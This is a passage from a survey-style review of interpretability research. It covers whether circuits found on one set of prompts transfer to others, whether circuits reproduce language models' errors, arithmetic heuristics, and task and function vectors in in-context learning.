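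The largest drop also involves the eighth box. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first box scored 0.80 on its own prompts and between 0.68 and 0.89 on boxes two to seven, but only 0.27 on box eight. The paper's text describes this as a fall from 0.93, but its detailed results show that 0.93 is the score of box eight's own circuit on box eight prompts. The sharp drop at the last box, rather than a steady decline as the boxes got further apart, suggests that the model treats the final item in the list differently. Rai and colleagues cite Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), who found three interacting mechanisms for this kind of question where earlier research had described one.

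### What a transfer in one direction means

The first and eighth boxes in Qwen are one of the 86 pairs that transferred in one direction, because the circuit for the eighth box scored 1.22 on questions about the first. The detailed results suggest a poor circuit as a third explanation for some of these pairs, besides inclusion and partial overlap.

Llama's circuits for indirect-object prompts fit inclusion. The circuit for prompts with three names scored 0.98 on both three-name and two-name prompts. The two-name circuit scored 0.90 on two-name prompts but 0.57 on three-name prompts. Because the two-name circuit works well on its own inputs, its low score on three-name prompts suggests that a third name requires additional steps. Network B, in which a separate mechanism acts on top of the old one, would produce the same pattern.

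Qwen's circuit for lists of three boxes scored about as poorly on its own prompts (0.41) as on lists of four to eight boxes (0.40 to 0.47). Every transfer to the longer lists still counted as a failure, because the circuits for those lists scored between 0.73 and 1.06 on their own prompts.

The same circuit also scored only 0.82 on lists of two boxes, compared with 1.11 for the dedicated circuit. Every other circuit in the group scored above 0.41 on the three-box prompts. All six pairs that include this variant therefore count as one-way, although the most likely explanation is that the search found a poor circuit.

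Even a small shortfall can count as a failure on the addition task because its noise floors are so low. No addition circuit fell short of another variant's own circuit by more than about 0.03, yet two of the five pairs count as one-way.

A one-way result is hard to interpret without the circuit's score on the inputs it was found on. A circuit that scores well on those inputs but badly on others suggests that the model's computation changed, while one that is equally mediocre on all of them provides little evidence about the model.

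### How far the two groups disagree

An experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues shows that whether a circuit counts as failing depends heavily on the standard used. They removed the ten unrelated words from the copying prompts, then compared the 160-million-weight model's circuits for the short and standard prompts. The table gives each circuit's accuracy in per cent.

| Circuit | On short prompts | On standard prompts |
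|---|---|---|
| Found on short prompts | 82.7 | 80.4 |
| Found on standard prompts | 88.9 | 92.4 |

The circuit found on short prompts lost only 2.3 percentage points of accuracy when tested on standard prompts, which Bayat Makou and colleagues count as successful transfer. But on standard prompts it was 12 points less accurate than the circuit found on those prompts. By Rai and colleagues' standard, a shortfall of that size would probably count as a failure, and transfer between the two prompt types would succeed in only one direction.

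The groups also searched for circuits differently. Rai and colleagues ranked edges by their estimated effect and kept the top 5%, while Bayat Makou and colleagues removed edges one at a time with ACDC. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried the ranking method with the same number of edges as ACDC, its circuits recovered no more than about 15% of the accuracy of the four larger models. Such circuits can still do well on Rai and colleagues' tests, which measure how much higher the model scores the right word than particular wrong ones. Accuracy is a stricter measure because the right word has to score higher than every other word in the vocabulary.

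The two groups' results agree on similar tasks. Sequence completion is close to the copying task, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions. In both sets of results, shared edges also predict transfer poorly. Among the pairs that Rai and colleagues tested, the median Jaccard similarity was 0.54 for those that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for those that transferred in only one direction.

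The remaining differences mostly reflect what the researchers changed. A rare word leaves the structure of a copying problem unchanged, whereas a third name or a different position in a list may require other steps. The evidence fits a model that reuses its mechanism when the words change and sometimes adds to it or replaces it when the problem's structure changes. Only seven of the 136 pairs give strong evidence of replacement, but the other 129 don't establish that the mechanism was shared.

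### Grouping inputs before the search

Rai and colleagues' faithful circuit for sums and boxes contained two mechanisms, and they found the same effect in other mixtures of tasks. Using the refined estimate of each edge's effect, they tested ten combinations of a model and a pair of tasks, and every circuit from an equal mixture scored at least 0.46 on both tasks. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit for sequence completion scored −0.47 on indirect objects, but the circuit from the mixture scored 0.63 on both tasks. Even when only 30% of the prompts were for indirect objects, the circuit was 88% as faithful on that task as a dedicated one. With the cruder estimate, two of nine combinations were exceptions. In one of them, the circuit from the mixture worked for sums but scored only 0.08 on boxes.

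To address this, they group the prompts before looking for circuits. For each prompt, they score every edge and keep the smallest set that accounts for 99% of the total score. They compress each result to 20 numbers, use a standard clustering procedure to group prompts with similar edges, and find one circuit per group. The procedure does not use task or variant labels.

When several tasks were mixed together, every group contained prompts from only one task. In the seven pairs that had failed in both directions, all the indirect-object prompts and 87% to 99% of the box prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. However, different groups' circuits clearly covered different variants in only four of these seven pairs, and random groups' circuits did so in two. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. The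 researchers also had to specify the number of groups within a task, because the automatic rule typically found ten where there were two or three variants.

Edge similarity can also be a poor guide to whether circuits share a mechanism. In Llama, the method separated sums of two numbers perfectly from sums of three, although each circuit worked as well on the other's prompts as the dedicated circuit did. In Qwen, it could not separate box prompts with commas from those with full stops, although the circuits had transferred in only one direction. The full-stop circuit scored 0.45 on its own prompts, while the comma circuit scored 1.07 on those same prompts, so here too the one-way transfer is better explained by a poor circuit than by a change of mechanism. The method's groups are best treated as hypotheses for a transfer test, which is how Rai and colleagues describe them.

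### Circuits for single prompts

Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for each prompt in the indirect-object task. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe these circuits as falling into recurring families that depended on the prompt's template, in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. An attention head that copies the correct name to the output could keep that role across templates while the signals inside it changed completely.

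This finding complicates both kinds of comparison. A transfer test that treats each head as a unit would count the head as shared and miss the change in its signals. But Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one family works on prompts from another, so the families' circuits could also be different selections from routes that do the same job.

In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had already shown that the published indirect-object circuit could fail systematically on ordinary inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite this result as a reason to question whether each task has one stable circuit. The model may use another mechanism on those inputs, or the published circuit may only be incomplete.

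### Photographs

In image networks, a circuit may consist of the units needed to recognise one class of object. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues argue in *Certified Circuits* (2026) that the usual searches for circuits fit their example pictures too closely. For example, a circuit found from photographs of crocodiles on land may do badly on crocodiles in water.

Their method deletes each example picture at random with probability p, searches for a circuit with the pictures that remain, and repeats this many times. A unit belongs to the final circuit if more than a share τ of the searches select it. If more than that share reject it, it stays out, and otherwise the method leaves it undecided. With high confidence, none of the firm decisions would change if someone added, removed or replaced up to r pictures, where

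r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, for example, log 0.55 / log 0.9 is about 5.7, so r is 5.

The researchers tested circuits in two ResNets and a vision transformer on ImageNet and four shifted datasets, including ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. On the shifted images, the new circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer units. However, the guarantee covers a few changed examples, not a shift in the whole distribution.

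Both kinds of circuit came from the same network and were tested on the same shifted pictures, so the improvement must come from a better choice of units. At least some of the ordinary circuits' failures on shifted pictures therefore happened because the search chose units poorly, and those failures aren't evidence that the network switched to another mechanism.

The copying circuits are a counterexample to Anani and colleagues' further claim that a circuit can't be expected to work on shifted data if it changes when its examples change slightly. In the largest Pythia model, only about a quarter of the edges recurred in all three searches, yet the circuits were nearly as accurate on other frequency ranges as on their own. An unstable circuit can transfer well if the edges that differ between searches are interchangeable.

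### How unfamiliar the inputs were

The shifted photographs are the clearest distribution shift among these experiments, since the networks learned from ordinary ImageNet pictures and lose accuracy on corrupted ones. The change in word frequency is a mild covariate shift, in which the rule for the right answer stays the same. The most common words in the four ranges are about 150 times as frequent in training as the rarest (3.5 × 3.5 × 3.5 × 3.5), but every word occurred in training, and the main comparison left out a still rarer range because it had only 97 suitable words. The four larger models also answered at least 92.9% of the prompts correctly in every range, so there were few failures to explain.

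Rai and colleagues did not measure how often each kind of prompt occurred in training, so it is unclear whether the prompts they compared differ in familiarity. "Person X" may well be rarer than "Mary" in such a sentence, but a question about the eighth box is not obviously less familiar than one about the first. Their results show that a model can process two kinds of input differently, which could happen even if both were common in training.

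Their figures for GPT-2 Small also suggest that accuracy is a poor guide to whether the mechanism has changed. Replacing names with "Person X" labels left accuracy on the indirect-object task above 98%, but the circuit found on each set of prompts did not transfer fully to the other set. An extra sentence cut accuracy from about 99% to 68%, and a third name cut it to 61%, but in both cases one of the two circuits still transferred. However, the circuits account for how strongly the model favours the right word on average, so they don't show which computation produced the wrong answers.

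## Whether the mechanism behind correct answers explains the errors

A circuit can match a model well on average without explaining any of the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) checks how often circuits give the same wrong answers as the models they came from.

### Agreement on correct answers and on errors

For each prompt, the researchers fixed a list of possible answers and took the one with the highest score as the model's choice. They did the same for the circuit, then calculated two figures:

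A_ok = the share of the model's correct answers that the circuit also gives

A_err = the share of the model's errors for which the circuit gives the same wrong answer

A circuit can have a high faithfulness score and a low A_err. Suppose a model scores the right answer 3 points above a wrong one on 991 prompts and 0.5 points below it on nine. A circuit matches the model exactly on the 991 but scores the right answer 0.5 points above the wrong one on the other nine. The right answer's average margin is 2.9685 points for the model and 2.9775 for the circuit. If the empty network's average margin is zero, the circuit's faithfulness is 1.003, almost perfect, although it reproduces none of the errors.

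In the indirect-object task, GPT-2 Small has to choose between two names. Researchers tested a circuit identified by hand in earlier work and circuits from three automatic searches, replacing everything outside each circuit with its average activation. The circuits gave the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The handmade circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors.

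The handmade circuit reproduced only about 15% of the full model's errors, while random guessing would reproduce about half. Because there were only two names to choose from, the circuit gave the correct answer on the other 85% of the prompts that the full model got wrong. The circuit therefore largely lacked whatever pushed the full model toward the wrong name.

The automatic searches tried to match all of the model's output probabilities, including those for its wrong answers. It got only 135 of the 13,000 search prompts wrong, but rarity doesn't fully explain why the circuits reproduced errors less well than correct answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2 2B got 38% of the search examples wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of its edges reproduced 80.3% of its correct answers and only 54.4% of its errors. On the indirect-object task, giving errors half the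 total weight in one of the searches raised A_err from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered A_ok from 98.7% to 91.0%.

### Where the gap shrinks

The gap between the shares of correct answers and errors that a circuit reproduces can narrow because the circuit gets worse at reproducing correct answers. In one task, a small four-layer model had to predict the next argument name in the description of a Python function, and it was wrong on about 35% of prompts. When activations outside a handmade circuit were replaced with their averages, the circuit reproduced 77.1% of the model's correct answers and 35.8% of its errors. When they were replaced with activations from other prompts, it reproduced 47.2% of the correct answers and 38.9% of the errors. The gap fell from 41 percentage points to 8, mostly because the circuit reproduced fewer correct answers.

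A circuit from one of the automatic searches was an exception on this task, reproducing correct answers (65.6%) and errors (69.4%) about equally well. But this result depended on the method of ablation. When the researchers filled the ablated positions with constants tuned to match the model's output, the circuit reproduced about 90% of the correct answers and 60% of the errors.

Errors may also be harder to reproduce because they tend to have small margins. If a model favours the wrong name by 0.2 points, a circuit that is off by 0.3 can reverse the choice, but the same discrepancy wouldn't change a correct answer with a margin of 3. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing errors with correct answers that had nearly the same margin. In the indirect-object task, they could pair 805 of 884 errors. The handmade circuit reproduced 94.9% of the matched correct answers and 14.8% of the matched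 errors, so small margins explain little of its gap. They explain more of the gap for the best automatic circuit, which matching reduced from 57.4 to 39.5 percentage points.

On some of the science questions, matching removed the gap between correct answers and errors. A circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1-8B's edges reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers to ARC-Challenge, but only 46.7% of the matched correct answers and 54.9% of the errors. This circuit was unreliable when the model's choice was close, whether the model was right or wrong. The indirect-object circuits, in contrast, consistently favoured the right name.

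### Restoring the missing heads

The handmade circuit has 26 attention heads, each at a particular position in the prompt. To find what it was missing, the researchers searched 3,574 possible additions for a small set that would reproduce more errors without losing many correct answers. They ultimately added 63 combinations of a head and a position.

They then tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. A_err rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, meaning the circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors, while A_ok fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure gave an A_err of only 17.3% to 41.3%. They also added a constant to the repeated name's score in the original circuit. For the same loss of correct answers, this reproduced only 20.4% of the errors, so the added heads supply information about particular prompts and not just a general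 bias toward the wrong name.

A quarter of the errors remain unexplained. The search directly rewarded reproducing the errors. The result shows that these heads can supply the missing influence, but a different set might have done so equally well.

### Tracing a recovered error

For the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the right answer is "Sara", but GPT-2 Small ranks "Courtney" higher. The extended circuit also gives "Courtney", while the handmade circuit gives "Sara".

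An attention head compares a query, computed at its current position, with a key at each earlier position, and copies the most information from the positions whose keys match best. In the known circuit, heads called name movers act at the end of the prompt, where they copy from an earlier name and raise its score. Other heads, called S-inhibition heads, respond to the repetition of "Courtney" by changing the name movers' queries so that they copy less from the repeated name.

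The restored heads add information about the object, "bone". This changes what the inhibition heads read at the second "Courtney" and therefore the query they help form. The name movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

Zhang and colleagues checked this route on all 137 newly recovered errors. When they copied only the changed inhibition signal into the handmade circuit, the circuit gave the wrong name on 120 of the prompts. They then replaced the object information in the extended circuit with that from a prompt about a snack, and the answer became correct on 107. When they repeated this with the inhibition heads' outputs held fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. Most of the object's influence therefore passed through the inhibition heads, though 39 corrections didn't depend on them.

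In a second change, five heads in the first layer alter how the model represents the correct name, which changes the key that the name movers use to find it. Copying only the changed keys into the handmade circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Since 120 and 35 add up to 155, which is 18 more than 137, at least 18 errors must have occurred with either change alone.

### A separate mechanism or altered inputs

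The name movers that produce the correct answers also produce most of the recovered errors. The omitted heads change the signals that those name movers receive. This looks more like network A, where one cue outweighs another in the usual computation, than like network B, where extra units switch on.

The method of ablation also suggests that the omitted heads belong to the ordinary computation. The handmade circuit replaces their activations with averages, so it works as though every prompt mentioned an average object. It misdescribes the model when a particular object has an unusual effect. Every prompt in the task contains an object, so there is no obvious reason for the omitted heads to be inactive on the prompts that the model gets right. Measuring their effect on those prompts would be a more direct test.

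In Lyons's terms, the algorithm seems to stay the same, but it is harder to decide whether a processing parameter has changed. Having "bone" instead of "snack" is only a difference in content, though a variable that measured how strongly any object weakened the inhibition could count as a parameter.

The model made these 884 errors in 100,000 prompts, using the same templates that produced correct answers, so none of them required a distribution shift. If a circuit for familiar prompts fails to explain errors on unfamiliar ones, that alone is not evidence of a new mechanism, because the circuit may explain errors on familiar prompts just as badly. A fair comparison would measure A_err on both kinds of prompt.

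### Worst cases for known circuits

Two years earlier, in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had shown that averages hide large disagreements between circuits and models. They measured disagreement with KL divergence, which is zero when two output probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They tested the indirect-object circuit, a circuit for Python descriptions, and one for completing a range of years with a later year. For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations, for a total of a million pairs.

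The indirect-object circuit had an average divergence of 5.15 and a maximum of 14.64. This was a harsh test because the replacement activations could come from a prompt with a different object and place. When the researchers kept the object and place the same, the average fell to 0.59, but the maximum was still 8.83. The circuit for years was much more consistent, with a maximum of 0.60 in this gentler test.

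The prompts on which the circuit did worst looked ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The full model correctly predicted "Stephen", but the circuit predicted "Jacob". In all ten of the worst cases the researchers list from the gentler test, the full model was right and the circuit repeated the giver's name.

The circuit did especially badly on prompts about a kiss or a necklace, so the researchers suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit are normally dormant but become active when a romantic object appears. Such parts would resemble the extra units in network B, except that they help the model answer correctly. The evidence for dormancy is weak because the dataset had only eight objects, and a basketball also appeared in several of the worst cases.

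Another explanation, from the later tracing work, is that object information always affects the inhibition heads, but the size and direction of its effect vary. This explanation is also incomplete, because the replacement activations in the gentler test came from prompts with the same object. Missing object information therefore can't by itself explain the circuit's failures in that test, though an interaction between the object and the particular names might explain them.

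### Using a mechanism to predict errors under shift

If a model's correct answers depend on a known internal variable, a researcher could predict whether its answer to a new input is right by checking whether it has computed that variable. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

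The more successful method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions. In the indirect-object task, the key variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name. Suppose a new prompt mentions Tom and then Anna, and the model answers "Tom". The researcher copies the activation that should hold "first" into a prompt that the model answers correctly, such as one that mentions Ben and then Lucy, where the answer is "Lucy". If the activation does hold "first", the output should change to "Ben". The researcher repeats this with several other prompts that the model answers correctly. The score is the fraction of exchanges that work, so nine out of ten gives 0.9. A low score predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is wrong.

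The second method, value probing, trains a simple classifier to read the variable's value from the activation. It uses the classifier's confidence in the most likely value to predict whether the model's answer is correct. For example, a probability of 0.98 for "first" suggests a correct answer, while 0.55 suggests a higher risk of error.

The researchers compared these methods with two common alternatives. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own output. The other trains a probe on activations at the end of the prompt to separate correct from incorrect answers, regardless of what those activations do.

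They used five tasks and changed the prompts for each in two ways. Besides the indirect-object task, the model had to judge whether a price fell within a range, name a city's country, answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad benchmark, and obey an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. The changes included typing errors, new wording and distracting text. The table gives the AUC-ROC for one change to each task. AUC-ROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

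| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after (%) | Best output probability score | Probe at end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency | 96, 91 | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object, Chinese names | 98, 83 | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| City's country, different language | 90, 86 | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| MMLU, distracting option | 65, 55 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
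| Harry Potter, new wording | 97, 92 | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings, and the researchers report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. The advantage was much larger in the first two tasks, where the mechanism is well understood, than in the last two, where the researchers knew only part of it.

The advantage also depends on the shift. On familiar price questions, the ordinary probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation 0.907. A new currency symbol reduced the probe's score to 0.627 but the simulation's only to 0.856. Many activations happen to distinguish right from wrong answers on familiar prompts, but few still do when the prompts change, and those tend to be the ones that affect the model's output.

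In another test, the model saw two example cities from the same country, each labeled with that country, before it had to name the country of a third city. The researchers varied the country used in the examples. With Vietnamese examples, the model's accuracy was 89%, and output probabilities predicted its errors about as well as counterfactual simulation did, with scores of 0.933 and 0.932. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best output probability score fell to 0.739, while the simulation's score was nearly unchanged at 0.931.

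### What a failed exchange reveals

These results show that a model's errors on changed prompts often occur when a variable behind its correct answers is missing or unclear. They do not show whether the model ran its usual computation and produced an unclear value or another computation supplied the answer without using that variable, because an exchange can fail in either case.

Huang and colleagues note that value probing can give low confidence either when an activation lies between the regions for two known values or when it lies outside all of them. The first case would fit the usual computation with two values nearly tied. The second is a better reason to look for an unusual computation, although the usual one could also produce such an activation from an unfamiliar input.

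Their results also suggest that right and wrong answers share some steps. Exchanging certain activations in earlier layers had strong effects, but those activations were poor predictors of correctness. The researchers think this is probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. If so, right and wrong answers diverge later, as they would if the same early computation fed a step that sometimes went wrong.

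The source of the expected result also matters. For the indirect-object task, the method allows a researcher to infer the position from either the new prompt or the model's answer to it. Using the prompt amounts to already knowing the right answer. Using the model's answer avoids this but can miss an error in which the model clearly encodes the wrong position, because the exchanges will then produce exactly what the wrong answer implies.

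Huang and colleagues define "shift" relative to the steps that should solve the task, because the model's training data are often unavailable. They kept those steps the same, changed other features of the prompt, and selected changes that reduced accuracy. Under this definition, a prompt with typing errors counts as shifted even if the training data contained many like it.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

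The indirect-object circuit has a few groups of heads with recognisable functions, but arithmetic can look quite different. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete short sums such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and units in the middle and later layers raise the scores of possible answers. About 200 units in each of those layers, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough for each operation. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

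Each of these units follows a narrow rule. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond, for instance, when a number is even or falls in a certain range. For 226 − 68, several units each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest, though no single unit computes the answer. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics and could assign 91% of the important units to recognisable types of rule.

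They tested the account by switching off all the units of one type. On prompts where those units' rule applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other prompts. Other rules still supported the answer, so accuracy didn't collapse. Switching off units from several of the rules that applied to a prompt lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of units whose rules didn't apply.

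An error can therefore occur without any new rule taking over. Suppose three rules add 2, 2 and 1 points to the score of 158, for a total of 5, while 168 gets 4 points, so the model correctly answers 158. If one of the two-point rules fails to respond to this particular pair of numbers, 158 drops to 3 points and the model answers 168, even though the other rules haven't changed.

The researchers compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect completions to see whether the mechanism behind correct answers also explains the errors. On average, more rule-following units should have applied to the prompts with incorrect completions than to those with correct ones. But the units' combined support for the right answer was slightly lower, either because some failed to respond or because they raised the right answer's score too little.

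This evidence is modest because the difference was small and the comparison measured support for the right answer without explaining why the network gave a particular wrong one. By the standard Zhang and colleagues propose, a full account of the errors would also have to reproduce those wrong answers.

Nikankin and colleagues consider a separate arithmetic algorithm unlikely because the model's accuracy depended on these rules throughout training. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant units per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every training stage they examined. But they tested only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the results provide weaker evidence about the mechanism behind its errors. Deng et al., in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, similarly describe multiplication as a series of increasingly complex shortcuts instead of a learned algorithm.

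### One mechanism or many

Whether this counts as one mechanism depends on the level of description. The model has hundreds of rules at the level of single units, and two sums may use rather different sets of them. At a coarser level, every sum goes through the same process, in which units add to the scores of candidate answers and the model outputs the answer with the highest total.

Lesion experiments don't settle whether a model does arithmetic with separate mechanisms or a shared process. Removing one type of rule hurts performance on some problems more than others, which suggests separate parts, but the model still solves most of the affected problems, which suggests a shared process. The four operations are also partly separate, since about 45% of the important units for each operation are unique to it. Anyone who attributes a failed subtraction to a different mechanism therefore has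 to say whether it differs from the mechanism behind successful additions, the mechanism behind other subtractions, or the usual set of rules for that same problem.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes some arithmetic errors at a coarser level. In long addition, a column may pass a carry of 0 or 1 to the next. The paper reports that the model's activations vary continuously between points that correspond to different carries. Correct answers cluster around those points, while errors lie along the paths between them, near the boundary between one carry and the next. On this view, the same continuous computation produces both correct answers and errors. This account may be compatible with the one based on narrow rules, because many such rules could together produce a quantity that varies smoothly.

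The mistakes models make in addition seem to fit a carrying process. *AI-rithmetic* (2026), an analysis of 10,000 addition problems, found that misaligned digits and carrying errors accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes and 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's. But outputs alone can't show whether a model carries digits step by step or combines rules that fail in similar places.

Other behavioural evidence suggests that a model can switch methods within one task. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) predicts how accuracy should fall as a problem gets longer, assuming that a single process with fixed settings handles every length. On addition, the prediction held for two of three models but failed completely for Gemini Pro. When the prompt made the models follow a set digit-by-digit procedure, the prediction held for all three. The researchers suspect that Gemini Pro normally uses different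 algorithms for different lengths. The result fits that explanation, but the only evidence is accuracy, and writing out each step also changes the task.

### Errors in shared components

The work on names, changed prompts and arithmetic supports the view that many errors pass through components that also produce correct answers, and that the difference lies in the signals those components receive or in how strongly they respond. A circuit built from average successes tends to leave out this variation, so it can describe how a model succeeds but be misleading about how it fails, even when no second mechanism exists.

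The evidence is weakest for errors on unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues traced errors to their causes only on ordinary prompts, while Huang and colleagues, who studied changed prompts, predicted errors without tracing their causes. A direct test would take the circuit that reproduces a model's errors on ordinary inputs and measure how many of the model's errors on unfamiliar inputs it also reproduces. If the circuit reproduced both equally well, a shared mechanism would be the better explanation. If it reproduced only the errors on ordinary inputs, researchers could restore the parts of the model left out of the circuit and check whether those parts had any effect on the model's output for ordinary inputs.

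## Inputs that change how a network processes

In the prompt about Sara and Courtney, information about a bone changed how GPT-2 Small's attention heads searched for a name, so part of the prompt's content affected how the network processed the rest. Cases like this blur Lyons's distinction between content and processing parameters. A network's weights are fixed and it has no separate controls for its general settings, so anything that varies from one input to the next, whether it represents a bone, a task or a tone of voice, has to take the form of activations.

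### A change of input as a change of weights

Suppose a layer multiplies an activation a by its weights W, and earlier text in the prompt (the context) adds d to that activation. The layer then computes

W(a + d) = Wa + Wd

To get the same result without the context, we need a weight change M such that Ma = Wd. One solution is

M = (Wd)aᵀ / |a|²

Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and |a|² is the sum of its squared entries. Since aᵀa = |a|², multiplying M by a gives exactly Wd. Therefore

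W(a + d) = (W + (Wd)aᵀ/|a|²)a

The rows of M are all multiples of aᵀ, which makes M a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind of weight change.

Take a = (1, 2), d = (1, 0), and let W be the identity matrix, which leaves activations unchanged. Then Wd = (1, 0) and |a|² = 1 + 4 = 5, so M has the rows (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 0). The new weights, W + M, have the rows (1.2, 0.4) and (0, 1). Multiplying them by a gives (1.2 + 0.8, 2) = (2, 2), the same output that the original weights give for a + d. It is therefore impossible to tell from the layer's output alone whether the input or the weights changed.

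Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind for transformers in *Learning without training*. In their version, d is the difference that the context makes to an attention layer's output, and W is the first set of weights after that layer. They show that M is the smallest change to W, measured by the sum of its squared entries, that reproduces without the context what W computes with it. In a full stack of transformer blocks, each block also needs a change to its constants. To check the result, they trained a ten-layer transformer to work out linear functions from examples in the prompt. They ran it with the examples, then without them but with altered weights and constants. The blocks' outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

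Training the ordinary layers directly on the same examples produced real weight changes. These and the equivalent weight changes reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions.

However, the equivalence holds for any d and any nonzero a. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog also changes an activation by some d, so that replacement is equivalent to a rank-one weight change. If this were enough to make something a processing parameter, no difference between inputs would count as a difference in content. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the network never carries out the weight change, and that the equivalence holds even for prompts without a task and for networks with random, untrained weights.

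### When the effect is general

The equivalent weight change depends on a. Applied to some other activation a′, it adds

Ma′ = (a·a′/|a|²)·Wd

where a·a′ is the sum of the products of matching entries. In the example, if a′ = (2, −1), then a·a′ = 2 − 2 = 0 and the weight change does nothing. If a′ = (2, 4), then a·a′ = 10 and it adds (2, 0), twice the original effect. A weight change that reproduces the context for one word may therefore be quite wrong for the next.

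This is where Lyons's generality condition helps, because it requires a processing parameter to affect processing systematically across a wide range of inputs. A context that adds the same d to every activation comes closest to meeting it. For a layer with constants b,

W(a + d) + b = Wa + (b + Wd)

so the context has the same effect as new constants, whatever the input.

In a real transformer, d usually varies with the word the model is processing. Dherin and colleagues work out a simplified form of attention in which d = D·q, where q is the query computed from the current word and D is a matrix that depends only on the context. The context therefore fixes how d depends on the word. The researchers also looked for a single weight change that could replace a context for all queries. In a one-layer transformer trained on linear functions, they fitted such a change to up to 100 queries and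 tested it on 100 others. The more queries they fitted, the closer its outputs on the new ones came to the full model's. This is decent evidence that a context can have a general effect, though only for a very small network and one kind of task.

Adding a constant can also change how strongly a unit responds to its other inputs. Suppose a unit computes relu(x + c), where x comes from the current word and c from the context. If c = −1, raising x from 0.2 to 0.4 leaves the output at zero. If c = 1, the output rises from 1.2 to 1.4. So c determines whether the unit responds to this change in x, even though c and x enter the sum in the same way.

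### Vectors that carry a task

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model may answer "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether a model condenses the examples into a single activation and then applies it to the query. They ran the model on the examples with a dummy query, "Plum", in place of "Corn", and saved the activation at the final arrow in a middle layer. Then they ran it on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the arrow's activation with the saved one, which they call a task vector.

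Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, this procedure kept about 80% to 90% of the models' accuracy with examples. Without examples or a task vector, the models reached only 10% to 20%. The researchers also gave a model examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. When the examples showed how to form the past tense but the vector came from a task about "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, its output matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

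Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from individual attention heads. They first recorded each head's average output on prompts with good examples of a task. Next they gave the model prompts in which the examples had shuffled answers, restored one head's average output at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Averaging this rise over many tasks identified the most influential heads, of which they kept ten in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. The function vector for a task t is

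v(t) = the sum of those heads' average outputs on prompts for t

They added v(t) to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French.

| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, shuffled answers | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5 | 57.5 |
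| Llama 2 (70 billion weights), shuffled answers | 52.3 | 96.5 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights), no examples | 8.2 | 83.8 |

These figures cover only queries the model had answered correctly after ten good examples, so ordinary prompting would score 100%. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed if it beats the model's performance without examples and comes close to its performance with them. On prompts without examples, GPT-J's vectors clearly meet the first condition but not the second.

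The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J the text "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", with various words in place of x. The model completed it with an antonym 2.4% of the time without the antonym vector and 52.7% of the time with it.

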